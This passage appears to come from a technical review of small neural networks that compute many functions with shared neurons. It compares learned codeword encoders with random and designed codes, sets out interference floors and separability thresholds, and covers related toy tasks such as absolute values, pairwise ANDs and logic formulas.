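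To test whether the codeword alone identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values that feature i produces and placed them on the codeword neurons of feature j. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the decoder's largest output was always j's. So the choice of neurons determines which of the decoder's outputs is largest, regardless of the exact values on them. The test is fairly easy, though, because the correct output is several times larger than any leak when one feature is active. It doesn't show whether the decoder can still tell features apart when several codewords are active together.

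### One active feature in numbers

Suppose feature 42 has the value 1 and a codeword of six neurons, and all other features are zero. The encoder values below are the paper's averages. The decoder values are estimates based on treating the decoder as a scaled copy of the encoder.

1. Each of the six codeword neurons receives 0.34. The other 44 receive −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero.
2. Output 42 reads the six neurons with weights of about 0.40. It gives 6 × 0.34 × 0.40, or about 0.82, close to the measured slope.
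3. Nearly 60 other features use one of the six neurons. Each of their outputs receives 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.14 from the shared neuron. Their small negative weights on the other five, about −0.023 each, take away 0.04 and leave an error of about 0.10.
4. Roughly 40 features share no neuron with feature 42. Their outputs are about −0.05.

Any feature that shares two neurons with feature 42 would have an output of about 0.24. The squared errors in steps 3 and 4 add up to about 0.64, which is close to the square of feature 42's own output. Within the accuracy of the estimate, this is the minimum interference that the limit for 50 neurons allows.

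If feature 42 has the value −1 instead, the six codeword neurons receive −0.34 and output zero. The other 44 receive 0.02, and all the network's outputs are within about 0.03 of the correct value, zero. A purely linear network would have given −0.82 for feature 42, so the ReLU is necessary here.

Now suppose feature 42 has the value 1 and another feature, which shares one neuron with it, has the value −1. The two signals cancel in the shared neuron. With codewords, output 42 loses about a tenth of its signal and falls to about 0.72. If both features had only that one neuron, as in the example at the start, output 42 would fall to zero.

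### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

If codewords really are the mechanism, it should be possible to throw away the trained weights, keep only the list of which neurons belong to which feature, and still get most of the performance. Let B be a 50 × 100 table with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and a 0 everywhere else. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a new network as

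W_in = a · B + b · (1 − B)

W_out = g · pseudoinverse(W_in)

Here a is the encoder's value on the codeword, b is its value off the codeword, and g scales the decoder. Fitting these three numbers gave an L4 loss 1.13 times the trained network's.

The description has only three free numbers, but it also needs the table B, which holds 100 codewords. To test how much those particular codewords matter, the researchers replaced them with generated ones. Some were random, with a fixed number of neurons per feature. Others were biregular, meaning that every neuron also belongs to the same number of codewords.

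They tested both kinds as generated and after a procedure that reduces the overlaps between codewords. Each step of the procedure picks two features and one neuron from each feature's codeword, then swaps the neurons if this does not increase the sum of squared overlaps. The procedure runs for 800,000 steps and leaves the length of every codeword unchanged.

| Encoder | Decoder | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
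|---|---|---|
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, as generated | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Biregular codewords of 5 neurons, as generated | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Biregular codewords of 5 neurons, overlaps reduced | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
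| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, every value fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained from scratch | Tied to the scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

The best of the designed codes slightly beats the three-number version of the network's own code. A designer therefore only needs to know that codewords should be short and balanced and overlap as little as possible, not which ones training chose. Codewords of length five worked best, which fits the count of neuron pairs.

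This is better evidence than a description of the weights alone, because a wrong description would probably produce a much worse network. Even the crudest code in the table is about 15 times better than the naive solution. It also means that we shouldn't expect a decomposition method to find any deeper reason for a particular codeword than its low overlap with the others.

The researchers describe the network as an empirical instance of the random sparse binary codes of Hänni and colleagues, but call the match suggestive rather than exact. The wiring is similar, but a neuron in that construction needs two active inputs to fire, while a single positive feature in the L4 network activates its codeword.

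### The unexplained remainder

The last 12% or 13% of the loss depends on details that the three numbers don't describe. The encoder's values on the codewords vary, and forcing them to be equal makes the loss worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have lower values, which compensates for their load. The correlation is −0.82, so load accounts for about 67% of the variance.

That can't be the whole explanation. In a biregular code every neuron has the same load, yet the best values varied about as much as in the trained network, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 compared with 0.17. One possible reason, which nobody has checked, is that the overlaps still differ between features even when the loads are equal.

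The decoder's small departure from the pseudoinverse is also unexplained, but it matters less than it appears to. Replacing the trained decoder with the pseudoinverse raises the loss by 15%, while training from scratch with the decoder tied to the pseudoinverse raises it by only 5%. Most of the 15% therefore arises because the encoder had adapted to a slightly different decoder.

### The embedding and other sizes

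The main experiments drop the random embedding of the original model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored it in a separate run, with 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, but still left out the residual connection. The results were almost the same. The spread of errors was 0.031 in both versions, the codewords had 5 to 7 neurons, the three-number description had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, and the swap test succeeded in 99.9% of cases.

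This is unsurprising, since the two versions can represent the same functions. Reading the outputs with an exact inverse of the embedding, which removes the leakage between feature directions, changed the L4 loss by less than 1%. The embedded version is useful mainly because parameter decomposition methods were designed for features that do not line up with single input numbers. The paper does not report training with both the L4 loss and the residual connection, so it doesn't show whether the original architecture would also learn codewords.

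The researchers tried two other sizes, but measured only how evenly the errors were spread. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and an embedding of 500 dimensions, the coefficient of variation was 0.06. With the original 100 features and 50 neurons but an embedding of only 50 dimensions, it was 0.20. There the inputs interfere before they reach the neurons, as they probably do inside a language model. These results are weak evidence, because networks without codewords can also have even errors. The researchers call them indications rather than confirmations.

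An L4 loss can spread errors evenly across features without producing codewords. *How a 10-Neuron Network Serves 100 Features*, an undated online write-up, describes a much narrower network, with 10 neurons, trained on the same task at the same sparsity. All 100 features had nearly the same slope, 0.38 on average with a standard deviation of 0.017. But there were no codewords. Almost every neuron had a noticeable weight on almost every feature, and the weights declined gradually from large to small without a gap.

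Ten neurons are too few for codewords like those of the larger network. They form only 45 pairs, so 100 features could not even have a different pair each. The slope formula is also less accurate at this size. The minimum squared interference is 9c² instead of c², and the formula gives a best slope of 0.52, while the measured slope is 0.38. When interference is this strong, samples with several active features matter too much to ignore.

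### What the network gets wrong

The main plot in the L4 paper shows the squared error in each feature's own output, on samples where that feature is positive. A feature that the network ignores scores 1/3 on this measure, so the naive solution scores 1/6 on average. The L4 network does much better by this measure. Its slope of 0.81, rather than 1, gives an error of about 0.19²/3 = 0.012, and other active features add a little more.

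However, the measure leaves out the outputs of inactive features, which contain about 95% of the L4 network's squared error according to the calculation above. The paper reports the total fourth-power loss, which includes these outputs, but does not report the total squared error.

The formula gives an estimate of the missing number. With the factor of 1/6 from the naive baseline, it is

L/p ≈ ((1 − c)² + c²) / 6

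With c = 0.82, the loss per feature is about 0.118, compared with 0.083 for the naive solution, which ignores half of the features, and 0.167 for a network that always outputs zero. The network that shares its neurons among all 100 features should therefore have a total squared error about 40% higher than the naive solution.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report a consistent result in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. In a separate experiment, they trained five networks with each loss, all with 50 neurons, 100 features and no residual connection. At a feature probability of 0.01, the mean squared error was 0.00119 for the L4 networks and 0.00083 for the squared-error ones, or 0.119 and 0.083 after dividing by the feature probability. Borobia et al. had expected the L4 networks to have higher error because they optimise a different objective, and do not claim that sharing neurons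 improves performance on the task.

According to the formula, lowering every output of the L4 network by about 40%, to a slope of 0.5, would reduce its total squared error to the naive level but make its fourth-power loss about eleven times higher. The L4 loss therefore determines which codewords the network learns, among many arrangements with equal squared error, and makes the outputs stronger than they would be under squared error.

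The 10-neuron network is a more extreme case, because whether it handles 100 features or none depends on how one measures error. Its error in the features' own outputs averages 0.074, about half the naive solution's 0.15. But its total squared error must be at least 1.7 times that of a network that always outputs zero, since the interference alone adds 9 × 0.38² = 1.3 for each active feature of value 1.

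### Whether it computes 100 functions

Each of the L4 network's 100 outputs is close to zero when its feature is negative and rises in proportion to the feature when it is positive. This is a ReLU with the wrong slope, which no linear network could produce. The remaining question is how much error to tolerate.

If the standard is average squared error, the network trained with the fourth-power loss fails, because a network that leaves out half the functions scores better. But the limit of 0.083 means that no network with 50 neurons can clearly win by this standard, so it isn't a useful way to tell whether a network shares its neurons.

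Hänni and colleagues instead require every output to be right to within ε. For a single active feature of value 1, the naive solution is off by 1 on half of its functions. The L4 network is off by 0.19 in the feature's own output and, by the estimates above, by about 0.10 in most outputs that share one neuron with it, or 0.24 if they share two. So it computes all 100 functions to within about 0.25, as long as few features are active. It fails at a tolerance of 0.05, but so does every network of this size, since a bound given by Borobia and colleagues implies that 50 neurons with a linear readout cannot keep every error below about 0.09 for 100 features, even with one active at a time.

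A good reason to prefer the worst-case standard is that a later layer can remove many small errors, for example by ignoring values below a threshold, but can't recover a function that the first layer never computed. Thresholds work less well for continuous values, because an active feature with a value of 0.1 looks the same as a leak from a feature with a value of 1. The test network has no later layer, so it doesn't show whether training would make use of this kind of error removal.

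The network also computes only a very simple function. The codewords work because ReLU(0.34x) equals 0.34 · ReLU(x), so each neuron in a codeword calculates a scaled copy of the whole answer and the decoder only has to add the copies up. A reader of the online version argued that the idea should extend to more general functions if one replaced each neuron with a small block of neurons that computes the function and assigned each feature several blocks. Blocks that only one active feature uses would give exact results, but the errors from the other blocks would have to stay bounded. Nobody has trained such a network on this task, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list both richer functions and deeper networks as open questions.

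## Measuring the learned codes against random ones

Designed codewords do about as well as the ones the L4 network learns, and even crude random ones come within a factor of two, so it is unclear how much training contributes. Borobia and colleagues, who work separately from the groups in the dispute, built 400 small networks to measure this. About 120 are untrained controls, and most of the others learned the ReLU task with an L2 or an L4 loss. None has a residual connection, so the networks have no mixing to exploit.

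Their two measures treat the encoder as a code, with column i of W_in as the direction representing feature i. Both apply to the neurons' inputs before the ReLU and assume that every feature is exactly 0 or 1.

### A floor under the interference

Suppose a linear readout recovers every feature at full strength, so that output i is 1 when feature i alone is 1. The encoder followed by this readout is a 100 × 100 matrix with ones on its diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry is the amount that one feature leaks into another's output. With F features and d neurons, the average squared leak is at least

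(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons this is 50/(50 × 99), or 0.0101, so a typical leak is about a tenth of the signal. The proof takes four steps:

1. The diagonal entries add up to 100.
2. The matrix passes through 50 neurons, so it has at most 50 non-zero singular values, and their sum is at least the diagonal sum of 100.
3. The squares of 50 numbers that add up to 100 or more come to at least 50 × 2² = 200. The squared singular values have the same total as the squared entries of the matrix.
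4. The diagonal supplies 100 of the 200. The other 100 is spread over 9,900 off-diagonal entries, which is 0.0101 each.

This is the same limit as one unit of squared interference per feature, which determines the outcome under squared error. Borobia and colleagues do not claim the argument is new. It is standard in frame theory, which studies sets with more directions than dimensions.

The full-strength condition is essential because a readout that shrinks every output also shrinks the leaks. When an optimiser reduced the leaks without this condition, it drove the readout towards zero. In 25 of 36 runs, at least one feature had practically no response left to rescale.

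A code may not be able to reach the floor, and how close it can get depends on the leverage of its features. A feature's leverage h is the share of its own signal that the least-squares readout returns. The leverages of all features add up to the number of neurons, so here they average 0.5. Scaling a feature back to full strength also scales up the interference, and the smallest possible squared interference in its output is then 1/h − 1. With twice as many features as neurons, a code's distance from the floor is the average of 1/h − 1 over all features, which equals 1 if every feature has a leverage of 0.5 and is larger otherwise.

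### How many active features a linear rule can handle

Even when the average leak is small, a later layer may be unable to tell which features are active. The second measure tests whether it can, using a linear rule for each feature that compares a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs with a cut-off. The rule for feature 42 works for up to s active features if, for every combination of at most s active features, the sum is above the cut-off when feature 42 is active and below it when it isn't.

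The separability threshold κ is the number of active features above which no such rule exists. A κ of 4.49 means a rule exists for up to four active features but not for five. Borobia and colleagues report κ for the worst feature in each network.

A linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds κ exactly. It searches over the ways to write a feature's direction as a sum of the other features' directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Let P be the total of the positive multipliers and Q the total size of the negative ones. Then κ is the smallest possible value of the larger of P and 1 + Q. If both are at most s, some average of combinations with the feature on coincides with some average of combinations with it off, so no linear rule can always tell whether the feature is on.

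Codewords suggest why the L4 networks should handle about four active features at once. Suppose each codeword has five neurons with equal weights, and any two codewords share at most one neuron. A feature can then be detected by adding up its five neurons. The sum is at least 5 when the feature is active, and at most 4 when it is inactive and four others are active. With five others active, the sum can reach 5 even when the feature is inactive, so this rule fails.

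The table below gives the results at 50 neurons, from 20 networks of each kind. The last row is for a code that Borobia and colleagues constructed by hand.

| Code with 100 features and 50 neurons | Interference relative to the floor | Separability threshold (κ) | Active features with a guaranteed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L4 | 1.0006 | 4.49 | 4 |
| Trained with L2 | 18.56 | 1.00 | 0 |
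| Untrained random code | 1.0187 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Two features on each neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Why the L2 networks collapse

Without mixing, the L2 networks end up near the naive solution, and about half their features have very short encoder columns. In a separate run of five such networks, the leverages ranged from 0.0092 to 0.9942, while those in the L4 networks all lay between 0.48 and 0.52.

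A feature with a leverage of 0.0092 returns less than 1% of its signal. Scaling it to full strength raises its squared interference to about 108, compared with 1 for a feature with a leverage of 0.5. A few such features dominate the average, so the ratio of 18.56 doesn't describe a typical feature, and about half are almost free of interference. An exact naive solution would have an infinite ratio, because the features it ignores return no signal to amplify. The ratio also rises with width, to 32.3 at 400 neurons, but this may only reflect how close the networks come to erasing the features they ignore.

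Short columns also explain the threshold of 1. Suppose the direction of feature 42 equals 0.1 times that of feature 3 plus 0.2 times that of feature 8. A linear rule for feature 42 must score features 3 and 8 below its cut-off when either is active alone. The cut-off must also be positive, because the empty input scores zero and has to fall below it. The score of feature 42 is 0.1 times the score of feature 3 plus 0.2 times the score of feature 8, which is less than 0.3 times the cut-off. The rule therefore misses feature 42 even when no other feature is active.

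According to the paper's discussion, the worst feature of an L2 network is still separable when it is active alone. That holds for the wider networks, whose thresholds are slightly above 1, but not at 50 neurons, where the threshold is exactly 1 and the paper's corrected theorem gives no separable feature count.

### What a random code gets for free

The L4 networks come within 0.06% of the floor. This is weak evidence that training found an efficient arrangement, because an untrained code with random weights comes within 2%, and within 0.3% at 400 neurons. Random directions are spread evenly over the available dimensions, so every leverage is close to the average, and reaching the floor requires only an even spread.

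The last row of the table is a more extreme case. The code puts features 1 and 51 on the first neuron, features 2 and 52 on the second, and so on. Every leverage is exactly 0.5, so the code is at the floor. Yet features 1 and 51 have identical directions, so no decoder can determine which of them is active. The same network also ties with the naive solution under squared error, because neither measure distinguishes evenly spread interference from complete confusion of two features.

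Being close to the floor is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to share neurons. The relevant comparison is the separability threshold, where the trained code guarantees a rule for four active features and the random code for three. The practical difference is modest at this size, because exactly four features are active in about 1.5% of samples at p = 0.01 and about 9% at p = 0.02.

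Borobia and colleagues also compared 40 weight matrices from published models with the floor. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a language model's internal signals as sums of a few learned directions. All 40 were further from the floor than random codes of the same shape, by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders for a randomly initialised copy of one language model were within 0.7% of the floor. In these matrices, learning is associated with greater distance from the floor, the opposite of what one would expect if closeness were a sign of learning.

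### Training the encoder or only the decoder

An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its encoder and its decoder. To separate their effects, Borobia and colleagues froze a random encoder and trained only the decoder with the L4 loss. They compared ten of these networks with ten fully trained and ten untrained ones at each of three widths.

| Separability threshold | 50 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons |
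|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder trained | 4.47 | 6.01 | 8.06 |
| Only the decoder trained | 2.88 | 4.12 | 5.87 |
| Neither trained | 3.11 | 4.37 | 6.27 |

The threshold depends only on the encoder, so training the decoder could not have raised it. The agreement between the lower two rows is a consistency check, as the paper acknowledges. The small gap between them arises because the two codes scale their columns differently.

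With a frozen encoder, training the decoder traded higher interference for a lower L4 loss. The trained decoder had about 1.9 times the interference of the pseudoinverse, the linear readout with the least interference, but beat it on the loss by a factor of 4.4 to 4.7. In the fully trained networks, the decoder came within 3% of the least possible interference and still beat the pseudoinverse on the loss, by a factor of 6.6 at 50 neurons and 9.7 at 200. The paper concludes that training the encoder aligns the goals of low interference and low loss.

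Scale probably explains part of these factors. The comparison appears to use the pseudoinverse without rescaling, which returns each feature at about half strength. At 50 neurons, that alone would raise the L4 loss about elevenfold. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a rescaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Repeating the comparison with a rescaled pseudoinverse would show how much of the advantage remains, and the published weights make this easy.

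### The advantage in wider networks

From the thresholds at 50, 100 and 200 neurons, Borobia and colleagues extrapolated a value of 10.79 for 400 neurons and recorded it in the configuration file before training any network of that size. The ten L4 networks averaged 10.51, 2.6% lower. This shows that the threshold grows regularly, but three points are few for fitting a curve with two parameters. The gap between random and learned codes also narrowed at 400 neurons.

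| Neurons (with twice as many features) | Trained with L4 | Random code | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.60 | 1.18 |

The ratio of the trained threshold to the random one falls each time the width increases. The absolute difference also falls between 200 and 400 neurons, by more than the sampling noise. Over the whole range, the trained threshold grows roughly as the width to the power 0.41 and the random one as the width to the power 0.50. If both trends continued, the two thresholds would meet at about 3,000 neurons, but that is far outside the measured range.

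Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that for a linear readout to work for every combination of k active features, the number of neurons must grow roughly as k². A random code already achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. They extended the lower bound to on/off features and rules with a cut-off, which is the case that the separability threshold measures. Training can therefore improve on a random code by a constant or slowly growing factor, but the number of features that can be active at once will still grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons.

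However, the logarithms matter at these widths. Garg and colleagues guarantee a rate of the square root of d/log F, which grows with an average exponent of 0.41 between 50 and 400 neurons. Both measured exponents are therefore compatible with the theory, which doesn't predict whether the gap will close.

The slowdown may also come from too little training. Every network received 50,000 training steps, so the widest had the least training per weight. Borobia and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps at a fixed width, which would distinguish a real limit from unfinished training.

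Using more features per neuron also reduces the advantage. With four features per neuron instead of two, the L4 threshold at 100 neurons fell from 6.02 to 4.31. The random code's threshold was 3.40 with four, so the ratio between them dropped from 1.36 to 1.27. Doubling the feature probability during training left the threshold practically unchanged at 50 neurons and slightly lowered it at 200.

### The disputed networks

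An appendix to the paper applies both measures to "exactly the models under dispute", with five networks for each loss. That description is only partly accurate, because the L2 networks have no mixing and so correspond to the clean controls in the mixing experiments. The original 50-neuron network is not among them.

It would probably do well on the first measure. If its encoder spans the 50 directions that the mixing matrix favours, its interference should be within a few percent of the floor, because those directions are spread almost at random over the features. A network that gains its advantage from mixing would then score almost the same as the L4 network.

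The appendix also tests what the networks' outputs reveal. Borobia and colleagues set a few random features to 1, counted every output above ½ as "on", and checked whether this identified exactly the right features. They expected the L4 network's output to work for more active features than any linear readout of its encoder. It did not at first:

| Active features | L4 network's own output | Best linear readout |
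|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 84% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 74.5% | 29% |
| 6 | 43% | 14% |

The network did better only with five or more active features, where neither method was reliable. With one active feature, the L2 network was right in 49% of cases, as expected from a network that ignores half its features.

The L2 networks also behaved almost linearly in this test. Their neurons had negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero, only 4.6% of the time, and their decisions matched a linear readout's on 99% of inputs. For the L4 networks, these figures were 49% and 22%. The paper interprets this as the same distinction that earlier work on the two losses found by reverse engineering.

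But the test inputs are all 0 or 1, and ReLU(x) = x for those values. A network that stored its inputs and returned them unchanged would score perfectly on this test, though it would fail on the negative half of the training inputs. The test therefore measures how well the networks store features, not whether they compute ReLUs. The evidence on whether the L4 network computes ReLUs is its response to negative inputs.

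Later experiments replaced the fixed cut-off of ½ with one that each method tuned on separate data. They compared the network's output with linear rules trained on its neuron values after the ReLU. At 50 neurons both could reliably handle the same number of active features, and at 400 the L4 network could handle two more. This lead is not an advantage of non-linear computation, because the trained rules could have copied the network's output layer exactly. Borobia and colleagues checked the wider networks and found that the output layer also scored better on the data they had used to choose the rules, so the fitting procedure had missed a better available rule.

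### Worst cases and corrected claims

The separability threshold is a guarantee for the worst combination of active features and the worst feature, so it can be far below what a network achieves in practice. With 50 neurons, no set of linear rules can handle every combination of five active features, but the L4 network's own output was correct on about three quarters of random combinations of five.

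Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a random code needs a number of neurons proportional to k · log F, instead of k² · log F for the worst case, if the readout only has to work with high probability for a given set of k active features. Ranking codes by their worst case may therefore exaggerate or hide differences on typical inputs. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) also treat the two cases separately in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They give a sharp, computable criterion for the worst case in a similar model and apply it to random and highly symmetric codes.

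The restriction to 0 and 1 is harder to remove. If an active feature can have any positive value, one with a value of 0.001 is almost indistinguishable from an inactive one, and no linear rule can separate any feature in any code. The measure needs a smallest active value, but the toy models' training inputs go down to zero. The controlled experiments also cover only one task and at most 400 neurons.

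Outside reviewers found three false formal statements in the paper's first version, which had a different title. The current version withdraws two empirical claims that came from a faulty search for cut-offs. One was that a linear rule applied to the neurons' values before the ReLU clearly beats the trained network. Another withdrawn claim, that denser training inputs raise the threshold by a third, came from comparing networks with different numbers of features per neuron.

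None of these errors affects the thresholds at 50 neurons or the distances from the floor, which follow directly from the encoder weights. The comparisons between decoders deserve more caution, because most of the faulty procedures were there. Borobia and colleagues published the weights of all 400 networks and a list of the defects, so others can recompute the thresholds without training anything.

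## Other small networks trained to compute with shared neurons

The limit of 0.083 applies to networks with linear outputs and a plain squared-error loss. Researchers have also trained small networks on other tasks, usually with a different output layer or a different loss. Comparing these networks helps separate the task's effect on neuron sharing from that of the training objective.

### Absolute values

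The oldest example is the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022:

h = ReLU(W_1 · x)

ŷ = ReLU(W_2 · h + b)

The inputs are sparse and lie between −1 and 1, and each target is |x_i|. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without sharing, 40 neurons can therefore compute the absolute values of 20 of the 100 features.

At feature probabilities of 0.3 and above, each neuron served a single feature. At 0.03, a few neurons served many of the less important features, and at 0.001 every neuron served many. Gradient descent therefore found solutions with shared neurons under a squared-error loss, though this loss weighted features by importance, each 0.8 times as much as the one before.

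Those importance weights make it hard to tell how many functions the network computes. The 20 most important features have 98.8% of the total weight, so a network that computes only those 20 has about 1% of the loss of one that always outputs zero. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to compute the last few dozen functions. Elhage and colleagues based their case on plots of the network's weights rather than on a comparison with this baseline.

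The mechanism has been worked out for one network with a moderate amount of sharing. For example, a neuron might read feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and write to outputs 1 and 2 with weights ½ and 2, respectively.

- If feature 2 is −1, the neuron's value is ½. Output 2 is correctly 1, and output 1 receives a leak of only ¼.
- If feature 1 is 1, the neuron's value is 2. Output 1 is correctly 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should be 0.

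A second neuron then subtracts a large amount from output 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, which makes the sum negative, so the output ReLU turns it into zero. With a linear output, the subtraction would have to be exactly 4, but here it only has to be large enough. Elhage and colleagues did not fully explain a few other weights, which they believe act as small conditional biases.

### What an output ReLU changes

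The compressed computation model has no output ReLU, so every leak counts as an error. A rough calculation, not from any of the papers, shows how much a ReLU and a bias could help.

Take the earlier scheme of five neurons per feature, with no two features sharing more than one neuron. Such a set of 100 codewords exists for 50 neurons: a known combinatorial design has 99 codewords on 45 neurons, and the other five neurons form the last one. A single active feature with a positive value x then gives x in the right output and leaks of x/5. Now multiply every reading by 1.25, subtract 0.25 and apply a ReLU:

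- A leak becomes 0.25x − 0.25, which is never positive, so the ReLU removes it.
- The right output becomes 1.25x − 0.25, which is exact at x = 1 and never more than 0.2 too low.

The loss per feature is about 0.007, a twelfth of the naive baseline of 0.083. Samples with several active features raise it to perhaps 0.03 at p = 0.01, still far below the baseline. The limit no longer applies because the outputs aren't linear combinations of 50 columns.

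But adding this layer to the ReLU task would undermine the demonstration, because the 100 output ReLUs could compute ReLU(x_i) themselves and the hidden neurons would only have to store the inputs. The absolute-value task avoids this problem, since a single ReLU can't turn both 1 and −1 into 1.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden ReLU layer to copy its inputs, and it learned codewords under squared error. With ten features and five neurons, when the feature probability was 0.04 or lower, the best of 1,000 runs gave each feature its own pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. That network only stores features, but its code resembles the one that the L4 network learned four years later.

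Shi and colleagues note that squared error leads to sharing in storage networks but not in the ReLU task, and warn against concluding that storage and computation need different training pressures in general. The storage networks have an output ReLU and the compressed computation model doesn't, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast.

### All pairwise ANDs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the AND task for which Hänni and colleagues had designed weights by hand. Exactly three of 100 on/off inputs are on, and the network must compute the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 in all. Most runs used 1,000 ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear readout with no threshold.

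Newgas uses "compressed computation" differently from Braun and colleagues, to mean computing with too few neurons. Newgas reserves "computation in superposition" for working on inputs that already overlap. By these definitions, the L4 network without an embedding performs compressed computation but not computation in superposition.

The loss is a weighted root-mean-square error. When three inputs are on, 3 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have neither on. Newgas gave the three groups equal total weight, so an error on a pair with both inputs on counts 97 times as much as an error on a pair with one on, and about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with neither on.

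This weighting probably matters a great deal. The argument about missing directions also applies to ANDs with a linear readout. Under plain squared error, a network with 1,000 neurons has at least about 78% of the error of a network that always outputs zero. A network that computes 1,000 of the ANDs exactly and ignores the rest has 80%, so sharing neurons could gain almost nothing. The weights penalize missing a true AND heavily and small errors spread over thousands of empty pairs only lightly, which has a similar effect to raising the loss exponent.

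The trained encoder has a simple pattern. Each neuron has a weight on every input, and each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 (three quarters of the time) or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, their values are:

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B1) | −0.25 and 0.1 (B2) | Both weights −0.25 (C) | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
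|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Every neuron contributes to every output, and averaging over hundreds of neurons reduces the noise from the third active input. Newgas estimates that the variance of each output's error grows as s²/d, for s active inputs and d neurons. With the typical weights above and roughly normal noise, the formula gives an error of around 0.2 at 1,000 neurons, where the correct output for a true AND is 1.

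Combining the same four groups differently gives any other function of the two inputs, such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is on, so the encoder isn't specific to AND. Newgas also froze the encoder at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was higher by only a constant factor. This agrees with the proof by Hänni and colleagues that wide random layers already make every AND readable. Much of what training achieved was in the readout. It has about ten million weights because Newgas chose to limit only the number of neurons.

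Newgas argues that when few inputs are on, the dense circuit is more efficient than the sparse one Hänni and colleagues designed. The comparison reveals little about the sparse circuit at this network size. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that design connects an input to a neuron with probability 0.67 if the logarithm in its formula is natural, so it isn't sparse here. It also wouldn't work, because its readout has a systematic error. With the first two inputs and one other on, the readout for the first two averages 1.67. With the first input and two others on but the second off, it averages 1.34 when it should be near 0. The variance estimate leaves out this error, so training may have avoided the sparse circuit only because the network was too small for it.

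Newgas does not explain why training produced these weights, and describes the efficiency argument as approximate. With 10 or more active inputs, training often resulted in degenerate solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

### Logic formulas with one output

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to decide whether a logic formula is true. One formula has 16 on/off inputs arranged in eight pairs, and it is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on. The network has 16 ReLU neurons and one sigmoid output, and they trained it with cross-entropy loss.

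The researchers inferred the mechanism from the signs of the weights. Inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, and both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons have negative biases, so one active input usually can't make them fire, but two can. Neuron 4 is shared by four pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs. When both are on, they overlap on only two of the neurons that push the output toward "true", and another neuron pushes it away.

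The researchers could recover the formula from the weights alone. For each input, they found the other input whose weights were most similar in absolute size and guessed that the two formed a pair. The guesses were almost always right when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. The researchers had generated the formula themselves, so they could check the guesses against it.

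With 16 neurons for eight pairs, the network didn't need to share neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. In a harder test, they used 32 inputs and up to 64 clauses, each true when four particular inputs are on. Networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons began to make training errors once there were about as many clauses as neurons. One neuron per clause would have done as well, and Adler and colleagues write that these networks do not "really achieve" superposition.

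Their explanation counts the space in the weight matrix. A clause needs neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs. About half of the neurons vote for "true", and about half of their weights are positive. With j neurons, l inputs and k clauses, there is room for about

j·l / (16k)

such neurons per clause, and errors began when this number fell to between 1.5 and 2. Setting it to 2 gives k = j·l/32, so the limit equals the number of neurons only because the networks have 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the same formula predicts about twice as many clauses as neurons. The formula ignores overlaps between clauses, which matter more when clauses are short. According to the paper, networks trained on two-input clauses could handle far more clauses.

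It is unclear how much training contributes to these codes. Adler and colleagues compared the trained weights with random weights that had the same proportion of positive entries. In one series with 64 clauses, the neurons that a clause needs were only 1.7 to 2 times as common in the trained networks as in the random ones. Neurons that push the output toward "false" contribute a lot in some tasks and little in others, and the paper leaves the reason open.

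### A network that learns a Bloom filter

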